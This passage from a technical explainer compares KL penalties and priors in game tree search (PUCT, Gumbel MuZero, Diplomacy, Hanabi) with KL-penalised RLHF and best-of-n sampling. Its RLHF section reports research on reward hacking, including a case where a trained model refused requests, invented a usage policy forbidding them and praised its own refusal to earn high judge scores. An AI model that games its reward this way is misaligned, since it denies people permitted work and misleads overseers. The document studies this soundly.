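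The policies trained with KL(new, original), however, concentrated their probability about twice as strongly. On puzzles with a forced mate in exactly five moves, the typical probability of sampling the whole solution from the policy fell from 16% to 13%. With KL(original, new), it rose above 16%. Even when the policy kept a wide range of moves, training recovered no solution to which the original policy had given less than about 5% probability.

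Ota, Osa and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program on five board games, including Othello and 9×9 Go, without using search during training. Its network estimates Q-values directly. Each policy update maximises these values, with a penalty on KL(new, old) and a bonus for keeping the policy spread out. The program learned up to four times as efficiently as existing methods.

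Ota and colleagues use the previous policy as the reference, so the reference changes at every update. For simple games described by a table of payoffs, they prove that repeated updates converge to a fixed point, at least when the policies start near it, if the spreading bonus and the KL penalty are together heavy enough relative to the payoffs. A heavier KL penalty allows a smaller bonus, but the condition never holds without a bonus. In Matching Pennies, where one player tries to match the other's coin and the other tries not to, the policies converged with a bonus weight of 0.5 but kept oscillating with 0.3, at the same KL penalty.

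### Moves without an evaluation

The target shares above assume that the search knows the Q-values, but a move has only an assumed value until its first visit.

Suppose the search initially assumes that the rival with a prior of 1% and a Q-value of 0.5 is worth 0, the same as the favourite. With equal Q-values, the target is the prior for either direction of the divergence. The search first tries the rival after about 98 visits. At $N = 50$ the rival therefore has no visits, although the table gives it a target of 66.5%, and this delay is all that keeps the search close to the prior at that point.

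The first visit to the rival shows that its Q-value is 0.5, which raises its target from 1% to about 76%. Every pass now goes to the rival, but its share of the visits takes a while to catch up. It becomes the most visited move at about 200 visits, has 88% of the visits at 800, when its target is 91%, and reaches its target at about 1,600.

The delay makes the search miss both overrated moves and good ones, and at 50 visits the program cannot determine which kind it is missing.

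### Using the exact solution

A program can compute the target directly from its current Q-values instead of waiting for the visit fractions to approach it. Grill and colleagues expected this to help when the search makes few passes, because a small number of visits gives only coarse fractions, and a newly found promising move needs many more visits before the counts reflect it. They modified a scaled-down MuZero to use the target for choosing the move to play, for choosing moves inside the search (by sampling from the target), and for training the policy network.

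The two programs were each trained eight times on the Atari game *Ms. Pac-Man*, which has at most 18 actions. With 5 passes per move, the modified program learned faster and reached a much higher score. The two were close at 24 passes, and at 50 the modified program was only marginally better. Both used settings tuned for the original MuZero, so the comparison did not favour the modified program.

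With 5 passes, most of the improvement came from training the policy network on the exact target. With 50 passes, training or acting on the target made no noticeable difference, and the remaining gain came from using the target inside the search, perhaps because positions deep in the tree still have few visits.

Results were similar on Cheetah Run, in which a simulated robot learns to run from camera images. The researchers gave each of six controls five possible settings, so the search had 30 options. The modified program did better than MuZero with 4 passes. With 50, it learned faster but ended at the same level. In a comparison of final scores across tasks, the two programs were nearly equal on Cheetah Run (882 for the modified program, 887 for MuZero), but the modified program scored higher on Walker Run, a similar task with a different robot (644 against 533).

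These experiments support the view that visit counts roughly approximate the penalised solution, since the exact solution helps most where the approximation should be worst. Both programs used the same prior and $\lambda$, so the results don't show how a search without the penalty would perform.

### Gumbel MuZero

A search with very few passes can choose worse moves than its own policy. *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with three moves whose true values are 0, 0 and 1 and whose priors are 50%, 30% and 20%. Drawing moves from the policy earns 0.2 on average, but a search that examines only the two most probable moves and plays the better one earns 0.

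Gumbel MuZero chooses candidate moves at the root by adding a random number to the logarithm of each move's prior and keeping the moves with the highest sums, up to 16 of them in Go. The random numbers come from the Gumbel distribution, which makes the move with the highest sum an exact random draw from the policy. After evaluating the candidates, the program adds a scaled Q-value to each candidate's sum and plays the move with the highest total. Adding the Q-values can only change the choice to a move with a higher Q-value, so on average the program does at least as well as its policy.

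The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes such a guarantee as unusual among variants of Monte Carlo tree search. But the guarantee holds only if the Q-values are correct, and self-exploitation begins where they are wrong.

For training, Gumbel MuZero sets the policy's target in proportion to $P(a) \exp(\sigma(Q(a)))$. In Go and chess,

$$\sigma(Q) = (50 + n_{\max})\,Q,$$

where $n_{\max}$ is the visit count of the most visited move. This is the solution under the reversed penalty, with $\lambda = 1/(50 + n_{\max})$. The penalty starts at a weight of 0.02 and falls to about 0.002 when the leading move has 400 visits, which is far below PUCT's. A move that the search has not tried gets an estimate of the policy's average value in that position, so that the update doesn't punish the move for its lack of visits. Danihelka and colleagues also built versions of MuZero around each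 direction of the KL divergence, and both needed these filled-in values to be sure of improving on the policy.

On a 9×9 Go board, the original MuZero failed to learn when it trained with 16 or fewer simulations per move, while Gumbel MuZero learned reliably with 2. With 400 simulations per move, Gumbel MuZero performed at least as well as the original in full-size Go and matched it in chess.

A test of the Q-value scaling is more informative about the prior. Replacing the 50 in the formula with numbers up to 50,000 greatly weakens the penalty, yet it made little difference to playing strength on the 9×9 board. But in the Atari game *Beam Rider*, scaling up the Q-values too far lowered the score. Danihelka and colleagues chose that game because the screen does not show everything that matters, and they argue that the policy's knowledge helps when Q-values are approximate.

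The Go result suggests that a strong penalty at the root is unnecessary in that game. But the prior could still affect play, because it influenced which candidates the search considered at the root, and ordinary PUCT used it everywhere below.

### Adding a prior to other formulas

Weichart (2025), in *Variance-Aware Prior-Based Tree Policies for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, turns the argument round. He starts with a formula that has no prior, works out its implicit penalty, and puts a prior into that. The method has four steps, which he illustrates with UCT:

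1. Write the exploration bonus as a factor common to all moves times a function $h$ of the move's visit share $x$. For UCT, $h(x) = 1/\sqrt{x}$.
2. Find a convex function $f$ whose derivative is $-h$. Here $f(x) = 2(1 - \sqrt{x})$.
3. Turn the sum of $f(y(a))$ over the moves into a measure of distance from the prior, $\sum_a P(a)\, f(y(a)/P(a))$.
4. Differentiate again to recover a selection rule. The bonus becomes $c\sqrt{P(a) \log N / (1 + n(a))}$.

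For PUCT, $h(x) = 1/x$ and $f(x) = -\log x$, so the third step gives $\mathrm{KL}(P, y)$. UCT's penalty is a different divergence, related to the Hellinger distance, but its weight also declines roughly as $1/\sqrt{N}$.

With a uniform prior, the derived rule reduces to ordinary UCT, apart from a constant. A search without a learned prior is therefore still penalised, but for departing from an even spread over all legal moves. If an experiment replaces a learned prior with a uniform one and play gets weaker, the pull towards uniform play may be as much the cause as the loss of the learned prior.

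Weichart applied the method to a bandit formula that gives a larger bonus to options whose results vary more. The resulting version of PUCT beat the standard one on two games with random events in MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, and performed about equally on the deterministic ones. He trained the programs with 64 search passes per move and tested their policies without search. Variance is probably a poor guard against self-exploitation, because an evaluator that overrates a whole family of positions by the same amount produces evaluations that hardly vary.

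### A tree that follows the prior

PUCT uses both the prior and the Q-values to choose which moves to search. Frankston and Howard's method, RMCTS, allocates the search using the prior alone, so the Q-values don't affect the shape of the tree. At a position with a budget of $N$ network passes, RMCTS uses one pass to get the position's prior and value. It then divides the rest among the moves in proportion to their priors, with random rounding, and repeats the process at each resulting position.

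RMCTS distributes its passes according to the prior and uses the moves' values only afterwards. Starting at the ends of the lines, it computes the exact target $y$ at each position and uses it to average the values of the moves below. In an 800-pass search, a move with a prior of 1% gets 7 or 8 passes, however good or bad it looks. If that move needs another 1% move as a follow-up, the search has only about a 7% chance of examining the follow-up.

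Frankston and Howard's example shows that the penalty is still weak. The first move scores 1 for certain, and the second leads to a further choice between −3 and 2. With a uniform prior, averaging those two outcomes would value the second move at −0.5 and make the first look better. After about 1,000 passes, RMCTS instead puts 99.6% of its weight on the 2 and values that branch at about 1.98, so it gives the second move 98.4%. This is correct if the 2 is accurate, but if it were an evaluation error, RMCTS would carry almost all of the error up to the root.

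Ignoring the Q-values while building the tree weakens play surprisingly little. In 64 games of Othello with 256 passes per move on each side, RMCTS lost to the standard search by an average of 4 discs. With 512 passes against the standard search's 256, it won by an average of 7.2. It was also much faster, at 0.18 seconds per game against 2.3, because the shape of its tree is known in advance, so it can send positions to the network in large batches. The speedup is smaller in training, where the standard search can also batch positions from many games, but Frankston and Howard report that RMCTS produced networks of the same quality in about a third of the training time. Their tests used small networks and covered Othello, Connect Four and Dots and Boxes, all much smaller games than Go.

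## Fixed anchors compared: KL penalties in language models and human-like game play

PUCT's penalty pulls the search towards a prior that changes as the program trains. Other systems keep a policy close to a fixed reference policy, called an anchor. Developers of language models often do this, and researchers have measured how well it protects against the errors of a learned evaluator. Fewer experiments have kept game search close to a policy that imitates human players.

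### The KL penalty in language-model training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from a language model that can already follow instructions. People compare pairs of responses, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which response they prefer. Further training then pushes the language model towards responses that the reward model scores highly. The reward model scores responses much as the evaluator in a game program scores positions. It learns from a limited number of comparisons, so it overrates some responses.

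To limit the damage, developers penalise the language model for moving away from its starting point. Training maximises

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $r(y)$ is the reward for response $y$, $\pi$ is the policy in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model. The best policy has the same form as the reversed-penalty solution in the previous section:

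$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, solve the second formula for $r(y)$ and put the result into the first. The objective becomes $\beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi^*)$. Only the second term depends on $\pi$, and it vanishes when $\pi = \pi^*$.

Each extra $\beta$ of reward therefore multiplies a response's odds by $e$, about 2.7. Suppose the reference gives one response a probability of 99% and another 1%, and the rarer one scores 0.5 higher. The rarer response then gets 60% with $\beta = 0.1$ and 11% with $\beta = 0.2$.

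A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the usual implementation gives the reward at the end of the response and penalizes each token by $\beta$ times the difference between its log-probabilities under the two policies. These differences add up to the difference in log-probability for the whole response.

### Best-of-n sampling

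Best-of-n sampling is a simpler method that needs no further training. It draws $n$ responses from the reference model and returns the one with the highest reward. It has no explicit penalty, but it can move only a limited distance from the reference.

To see how far, rank all possible responses by reward, and let $u$ be the fraction of the reference's probability that falls on lower-scoring ones. For a single draw, $u$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of $n$ draws its density is $n u^{n-1}$, because the other $n - 1$ draws must all score lower. The KL divergence from the reference is then

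$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\left(n u^{n-1}\right) du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

This is about 1.8 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) at $n = 16$, 5.9 at $n = 1{,}000$ and 10 at $n = 60{,}000$. If the same response can appear more than once, the formula is an upper bound. With only two possible responses, equally likely, best-of-16 almost always returns the better one, so the divergence is about $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats.

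The density also never exceeds $n$, so best-of-n can't multiply any response's probability by more than $n$. If the reference produces a response 0.01% of the time, best-of-16 returns it at most 0.16% of the time, however much the reward model overrates it. A KL penalty sets no such limit, but the two methods are closely related. *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space* (2025) cites a proof by Yang and colleagues that best-of-n asymptotically optimises the KL-penalised objective.

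### Five differences from PUCT

| | KL-penalised training | Best-of-n | PUCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | KL(policy, reference) | bound on KL(policy, reference) | KL(prior, visit shares) |
| Strength | constant $\beta$ | weakens as $n$ grows | weakens as visits grow |
| Reference | frozen | frozen | retrained on search results |
| Scope | whole response | whole response | each position in the tree |
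| Untried options | must first turn up in a sample | must turn up among the $n$ samples | must wait for a first visit |

The direction of the KL divergence matters most for very unlikely options. As the previous section showed, PUCT's penalty hardly distinguishes a move with a prior of 1% from one with a prior of 0.01%, whereas the language-model penalty does.

The strength of the KL penalty, $\beta$, is constant, so longer training brings a language model closer to $\pi^*$ without changing $\pi^*$. PUCT is more like best-of-n in this respect, because its $\lambda$ falls roughly as $1/\sqrt{N}$ and a longer search therefore has a different target, one less restricted by the prior.

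The reference also behaves differently over a training run: a language model's stays frozen, while AlphaZero's prior moves as self-play continues.

The penalties also differ in scope. In a language model, the KL penalty applies to the total departure from the reference model over a response, whether that departure is concentrated in a few tokens or spread out. PUCT applies a separate penalty at each position, including positions where the imagined opponent is choosing. It never subtracts these penalties from the Q-values it passes up the tree, so once the search has found a strong line of unlikely moves, the line's value isn't reduced for being unlikely.

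In tree search, the main difficulty with an unlikely line of play is finding it. Suppose a line has two unlikely steps in a row, each with a probability of 1%. Under the language-model penalty, each step adds about $4.6\beta$ to the reward advantage the response needs, for a total of $9.2\beta$. In the tree search, with equal Q-values, the number of visits needed before the search tries the line grows from about 100 for one such step to about 10,000 for both.

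Language-model training is also slow to reinforce unlikely responses, because it has to sample them first. But sampling is random, so a response with a probability of 0.01% has some chance of turning up in any batch. PUCT is deterministic once the evaluations are fixed, so an 800-pass search without root noise will skip a move whose prior is below the threshold every time it is run on the position.

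### What the penalty does about overrated responses

Language-model researchers use the term reward hacking when training finds responses that the reward model overrates. It is the counterpart of self-exploitation in a game program. To measure it, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and treated its "gold" scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on its preferences, then optimised a language model against the smaller models.

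The small model's score kept rising, but the gold score rose, peaked and fell. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ as the distance from the starting policy, the gold score followed

$$d\,(a - b\,d) \quad \text{for best-of-n}, \qquad d\,(a - b \log d) \quad \text{for reinforcement learning},$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model. The best-of-n curve is back at its starting level by four times the KL divergence of its peak. Gao and colleagues chose that formula from experiments with up to 1,000 samples, and it went on to predict the results for up to 60,000.

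Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same point on its curve. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence is a poor way to compare the amount of optimisation across methods. A tree search and a fine-tuned language model that are both 2 nats from their references may therefore carry very different risks.

In a further experiment, Gao and colleagues varied the weight of the KL penalty. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. At a given distance, penalised runs got higher scores from the small reward model but not measurably higher gold scores. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to their settings.

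Over-optimisation also occurs in direct alignment methods, which train the language model on human preferences without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that these methods' win rates, as judged by GPT-4, follow the same formula as results from reinforcement learning.

Later results with stronger models are consistent with Gao and colleagues' finding about the penalty. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model against a 14-billion-parameter judge that scores responses from 0 to 9. A larger model, gpt-oss-120b, supplied the gold scores. All five runs, with penalty weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, showed similar reward hacking.

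Changing the judge had more effect than changing the penalty. When Liu and colleagues used judges that reason before scoring, the trained models also did well on the gold scale. But one model had learned to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that forbade it, and add a note praising the refusal. Both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1, the judge for the creative-writing part of the Arena-Hard benchmark, gave these refusals high scores. The model scored about 90% on that part of the benchmark, against a baseline of 50%. These runs had no KL penalty, so they don't show whether an anchor would have prevented this behavior.

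### Why the penalty fails to filter out errors

The simplest kind of error is random noise. Gao and colleagues show that if the true reward and the error are independent and both normally distributed, the expected true reward keeps rising with the predicted reward, but more slowly. This kind of noise therefore can't explain a falling gold score.

Rare but enormous errors can do more damage. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa et al., 2024) argues that a KL penalty does not help when reward errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are much more common than under a normal distribution. For example, suppose the reference model produces a worthless response once in a million times, and the reward model overrates it by 1,000 points. A policy that produces it 1% of the time gains about 10 points of predicted reward on average, at a KL divergence of only 0.08. Its true performance barely changes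 at first, but the penalty does little to stop it from producing the response more often.

This problem doesn't arise in board games if evaluations run from 0 to 1, because no error can then be larger than 1. It can arise when a learned model predicts unbounded rewards, as MuZero's can in Atari games.

Another limitation is that two responses with the same reward keep the relative odds they had in the reference, because the exponential factor in $\pi^*$ is the same for both. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) studies a reward that accepts both correct answers and hacks. In one setting, training without a penalty reduced the share of hacks among the accepted answers. A penalty with $\beta = 0.3$ removed that benefit, and accuracy fell from 97.8% to 82.1%. In such cases, the penalty helps only if the reference has a better mix of correct answers and hacks than training without the penalty would reach.

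PUCT has the same property, since moves with equal Q-values get visits in proportion to their priors. If the evaluator overrates a bad move just enough to match the right one, the prior determines which gets more visits. That is useful if the policy network judges the two moves more accurately than the evaluator does.

### How far to optimise

If the penalty mostly limits distance, the practical question is what the limit should be. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, relate it to the amount of data behind the reward model. In their model, the true rewards of possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. After $M$ comparisons, a policy at a KL divergence of at most $K$ can improve the true reward by at most

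$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of all responses that suit a given prompt. For best-of-16, $K$ is about 1.8 and the bound is $1.92\sigma$. Picking the best of 16 by a perfect reward would gain about $1.77\sigma$, so the bound is fairly tight.

Once $K$ passes $\log(1 + 2pM)$, moving further from the reference can't raise this bound and risks exploiting the reward model's errors. More data raises the limit very slowly. Aouad and colleagues trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and found the best gold score for each. These peak scores closely followed $\sqrt{\log M}$, which rises by only about 40% over that range. The fit was similar for best-of-n and for an approximation to the KL-penalised solution.

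Theoretical work on best-of-n supports a similar warning. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) assumes that the reward model has a root-mean-square error of $\varepsilon$ over the reference's responses. If the error is confined to responses with a combined probability of $3/n$, it can be as large as $\varepsilon\sqrt{n/3}$ on each of them, and $n$ draws will include at least one such response about 95% of the time. In the worst case, best-of-n therefore falls short of a good policy by at least about $0.17\,\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$, which doubles when $n$ quadruples.

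Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, are more favourable to best-of-n. They measure success by win rate, how often the chosen response beats one drawn from the reference, and the reward model's error by how often it misorders pairs. On these measures best-of-n is optimal if $n$ is well chosen, though too large an $n$ still leads to reward hacking. To prevent this, they penalise a policy only where its probability exceeds a set multiple $M$ of the reference's, and they prove that the performance of this method does not decay as $n$ grows.

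The worst case requires a small average error but large errors on rare responses. A value network trained mainly on positions from trained play could likewise have large errors on rare positions, and a longer search could expose them much as a larger $n$ does.

### Where the KL penalty stands now

By 2026, the KL penalty was one of several options. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports better results for it than Gao and colleagues do. Training without any penalty mostly produced modest gains over the starting model, while a KL penalty worked "decently well". Resetting the reference during training sometimes worked better still. Penalizing the size of the training gradient worked best in most tests, and its advantage was largest when the reward model was weak.

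This result may be consistent with the finding that a KL penalty acts like early stopping. A training run that continues past its peak will end with a worse policy than one that a penalty holds near the peak, even if both runs pass through equally good policies.

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) replaces the token-by-token KL penalty with a constraint on the reward model's internal representation of responses, which is meant to leave the policy more freedom. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the KL penalty a "last-resort hedge" that limits the harm a flawed reward can do but doesn't fix the reward. It also cites large-scale training runs that use no KL penalty, including one that improved reasoning with rule-based rewards.

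The evidence favours this more limited view of the KL penalty. The penalty keeps a policy close to its anchor, which helps when moving further away would do harm. It has not reliably distinguished real improvements from errors at the same distance from the anchor.

### Search anchored to human moves in chess and Go

In language models, the reference policy is mainly a safe starting point, but some game researchers want the program to resemble its reference. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) used an ordinary PUCT search with a policy network trained to imitate people. The researchers did not retrain the network on the search's results, so the prior served as an anchor.

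The chess experiments used Maia, a set of networks that imitate players at particular ratings on the website Lichess. The Go experiments used a network trained on about 73,000 professional games. Both searches made 50 passes per move. The next table shows how often the program's first choice matched the human's move, and how often the program beat the same network playing without search. The chess figures are for the Maia network that imitates players rated 1900 to 1999.

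| Exploration constant | Chess: matching moves | Chess: win rate | Go: matching moves | Go: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 53.2% | – | 57.8% | – |
| 10 | 53.6% | 72.2% | 58.1% | 73.2% |
| 5 | 54.0% | 79.5% | 58.3% | 80.5% |
| 2 | 54.3% | 88.0% | 58.5% | 87.6% |
| 1 | 53.8% | 92.2% | 58.1% | 94.6% |
| 0.5 | 52.4% | 94.4% | 57.1% | 96.4% |

A moderate search made the program both stronger and more human-like, probably because human players look ahead too. In chess, search increased the share of human moves the program matched, and the gain was larger for stronger players and for games with more thinking time. For players rated around 1900, the gain rose from 0.8 percentage points in three-minute games to 2.2 in the slowest games tested.

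The best match used a heavy penalty. With 50 passes and $c = 2$, $\lambda$ is about 0.29 on the paper's scale from −1 to 1, equivalent to 14 percentage points of winning chances. That is more than three times its value in an 800-pass search with $c = 1.25$.

The anchor kept play human-like here. A self-play program also stays near its policy, but that policy isn't human. Jacob and colleagues found that KataGo's networks matched only 35% to 43% of the professionals' moves. The anchor didn't add strength in this range, since the win rate kept rising as the penalty weakened. If the value network's errors were misleading the search, the harm did not outweigh the benefit of searching with 50 passes and a constant of 0.5.

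The delay before a first visit also affected the experiment. Humans sometimes played moves that the search had not visited, so the visit shares gave those moves a probability of zero. This makes the cross-entropy infinite, and cross-entropy is a standard measure of how well a distribution predicts human choices. For that measurement, the researchers replaced the visit shares with the exact penalised solution from *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*. They left out the extra visit that the paper adds for every legal move, because in Go up to 362 added visits would have far outnumbered the 49 real ones. The resulting distribution predicted human moves better than the imitation network did in both games.

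### Shared conventions in Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. They write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. Success depends on cooperating with some of the other players. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk, so they have to infer each other's intentions from their moves.

PUCT is unsuitable for simultaneous moves, so Jacob and colleagues built piKL-hedge. It repeatedly simulates the current turn, shifting each player's policy towards actions that would have done well against the other players. A penalty of $\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\text{policy}, \text{anchor})$, with a constant $\lambda$, keeps each policy close to an anchor that imitates human players. In the long run, each policy is proportional to the anchor times $\exp(Q/\lambda)$, as in language-model training. PUCT's penalty takes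 the KL divergence in the opposite direction, but Jacob and colleagues found that the exact form mattered less than having some reasonable penalty.

One piKL-hedge program played against six copies of the imitation policy. If all seven players were equally strong, each would average 14.3%. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the program scored 21.1% and predicted human moves as accurately as the imitation policy. It scored highest, 52.7%, with $\lambda = 0.001$. Without a penalty, the same search scored 46.5% and was less accurate at predicting human moves. The margin of error on each score is under 2 points.

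Here, unlike in chess and Go, a mild penalty made the program stronger, but the advantage depends heavily on the other players. All six opponents in this test played the anchor policy, which favoured the anchored search because it predicts that policy well. In a mixed pool of eight programs, the version with $\lambda = 0.001$ scored 32.9%, against 31.3% for an unpenalised search.

Even the unpenalised searches considered only the 30 or so most likely actions for each player under the imitation policy. The comparison therefore measures the effect of the penalty alone, not the effect of searching every legal action, which would be impractical in Diplomacy.

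A tight anchor can make a policy easier for an opponent to exploit, even if every evaluation is correct. Jacob and colleagues prove that in two-player zero-sum games, neither player can gain more than $\lambda \log(1/\tau_{\min})$ by switching to another policy, where $\tau_{\min}$ is the anchor's smallest probability for any action. If that probability is 1%, the limit is 0.46 for $\lambda = 0.1$ and 0.005 for $\lambda = 0.001$.

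Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, extended the penalty to self-play training, keeping the same human anchor throughout. Their program, Diplodocus, models the other players as a mixture of types, some closer to the anchor than others, by drawing $\lambda$ at random during the search. For its own moves after the first turn, it uses a very weak penalty, $\lambda = 0.0001$. The anchor therefore affects how the program models the other players much more than how it chooses its own moves.

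The program entered a tournament of 200 games with 62 human participants, each game with one program and six people. These were the programs' average scores:

| Program | Use of human play | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | anchor throughout training, heavier penalty | 27% ± 4% |
| Diplodocus-Low | anchor throughout training, lighter penalty | 26% ± 4% |
| BRBot | trained to beat the imitation policy | 23% ± 4% |
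| DORA | none | 13% ± 3% |

Diplodocus-High ranked first by Elo rating among participants with at least five games, and DORA ranked 32nd of 43. DORA did poorly because its self-play had converged on ways of cooperating that people don't use. It didn't lack skill in general, since its method had produced superhuman play in a two-player version of Diplomacy.

BRBot's own play had no anchor, but it did nearly as well as Diplodocus against people just by learning to play against human-like partners. Bakhtin and colleagues say the tournament can't clearly separate the two. The gap was wider in a pool of other programs, where the two versions of Diplodocus scored 28% to 29% and BRBot scored 18%.

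A program that began with networks trained on human games, but had no penalty afterwards, drifted away from human play and its conventions as self-play continued. By contrast, Diplodocus-High kept predicting human moves accurately while its score improved.

### Accuracy of evaluation in Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints. The highest score is 25. Jacob and colleagues trained an imitation policy on about 236,000 two-player games and used it in a search. For each legal action, the search samples the player's hidden cards many times, plays out the rest of the game each time with the imitation policy, and averages the scores.

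The guesses come from a second network, the belief model, which learned from games that the imitation policy played with itself. The evaluations depend on familiar play because the belief model is most reliable in situations that the imitation policy would produce, and because the playouts assume that the partner follows that policy.

When programs always picked their top-rated action, the imitation policy averaged 19.72 points. The other averages depended on how many players searched and whether the search had a penalty:

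| Players who search | No penalty | Penalty with $\lambda = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| One | 22.78 | 23.07 |
| Both | 19.98 | 23.72 |

The penalty makes the largest difference when both players search, because each search assumes that the partner is following the imitation policy. Without a penalty, that assumption is badly wrong, and adding the second player's search removes nearly all the benefit of the first. The penalty keeps both players close enough to the imitation policy for the assumption to work.

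The results with one searching player isolate a different error, since the partner does follow the imitation policy. Jacob and colleagues suggest that the unpenalised search does worse because it leads to situations where the belief model is unreliable. Their unpenalised search scored 23.49 when it calculated the possible hands exactly. Using the learned model instead lowered the score by 0.71 points, and the penalty recovered 0.29 points, about 40% of the loss. They did not test a penalty together with exact calculation, so some of the gain may have another cause.

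Bakhtin and colleagues make a related claim about Diplodocus. They credit anchored training with giving its value network accurate estimates in the situations that strong, human-like players create. They don't test this effect separately from the effect of the program's better predictions of other players.

Of these experiments, Hanabi gives the clearest sign that an anchor can protect a search from errors in its evaluator. But Hanabi favours anchoring because the evaluator was built around the anchor policy. Chess and Go programs use exact rules and have full information about the board, so departing from the policy's usual moves does not by itself make their evaluations wrong.

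## Does the prior keep search where evaluations are accurate?

In Hanabi, staying near an anchor seems to have protected the search from an unreliable evaluator. He and colleagues make a similar claim about MuZero. They argue that the prior not only speeds up the search but also steers it towards moves that the learned model predicts well. The argument has four premises:

1. The evaluator is more accurate on trained play than elsewhere.
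2. The prior favours moves that lead to trained play.
3. PUCT keeps the visits close to the prior.
4. Without the prior, the search would meet overrated moves often enough to choose them.

All four have to hold. For example, if evaluations were equally accurate everywhere, staying close to the prior would make the program more predictable but would not prevent any errors.

### A toy case

Suppose a position has 33 legal moves. Three are sound, each with a true value of 0.5, and they share 99% of the prior equally. The other thirty are odd moves, each with a true value of 0.2, and they share the remaining 1%. The evaluator's errors are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.05 for the sound moves and 0.3 for the odd ones.

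A program that evaluated every move once and played the one with the highest score would choose an odd move about 98% of the time. The largest overestimate among thirty odd moves averages about 0.6, so the highest-scoring odd move looks worth about 0.8 when it is really worth 0.2. The highest-scoring sound move looks worth only 0.54 on average.

If PUCT selects the moves and assigns an untried move the same value as the moves already tried, the search tries none of the odd moves before about 3,000 visits, because each has a prior of 0.033%. An 800-visit search therefore considers only the three sound moves and plays one of them.

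After about 3,000 visits, the search starts trying the odd moves one by one. With $c = 1.25$, about 15% of them look good enough on their first evaluation to get a second visit immediately. What happens then depends on the positions beneath the move. Take an odd move that first looks worth 0.81:

- If the evaluator judges the next position correctly, the second visit returns 0.2. The move's average drops to about 0.5 and the search goes elsewhere.
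- If the evaluator makes the same error in every position beneath the move, the average stays at 0.81. The move gets all further visits and becomes the most visited at about 4,000.

In intermediate cases, this move keeps its visits if about half of the error persists in the positions after it. The next table shows which type of move the program usually plays.

| Search | Errors vanish one move deeper | Errors persist |
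|---|---|---|
| 800 passes, learned prior | sound | sound |
| 800 passes, uniform prior | sound | odd |
| 5,000 passes, learned prior | sound | odd |

So the prior changes the move only if the search is short and looking deeper would not have corrected the errors anyway.

The result also depends on the value the program assumes for untried moves. If it assumes a loss, as MuZero does, it first tries an odd move after about 180,000 visits, even with MuZero's growing exploration constant. If it assumes a draw and is losing, so that the sound moves are worth only 0.3, it starts trying odd moves after about 30 visits. The prior therefore gives a program that assumes a draw almost no protection in bad positions.

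The example assumes that the policy network has picked out the sound moves. If one of the thirty odd moves were the best in the position, the same delay would keep the search from finding it.

### Accuracy on common and rare positions

Good evidence supports the claim that evaluations are better on the kind of play seen in training, including for programs that search with exact rules. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) trained AlphaZero programs of many sizes on Connect Four, with 300 search passes per move. A few positions recurred often in the training games, while most were rare. The frequency of the $n$th most common position was roughly proportional to $1/n^{\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ between about 0.8 and 1.

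Connect Four is small enough for a solver to work out the true value of each position. When Neumann and Gros compared the value network's estimates with those true values, the squared error tended to rise as positions became rarer, even though rarer positions were easier to solve. Rare positions tend to come late in the game, when there is less left to calculate, and the solver's computing time fell exponentially from the most common positions to the rarest. The networks did worse on rare positions apparently because they had seen them less often.

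A network can still evaluate common positions inaccurately. In Oware, a game in which players capture seeds from each other's pits, many endgame positions are common because the board empties out. The largest networks learned these endgames well but became less accurate on early positions, and they played worse than some smaller networks. The largest network's error on early positions fell during training, then rose again. Neumann and Gros suspect that it forgot the openings because the values it had to learn for them kept changing, while the outcome of an endgame is nearly settled.

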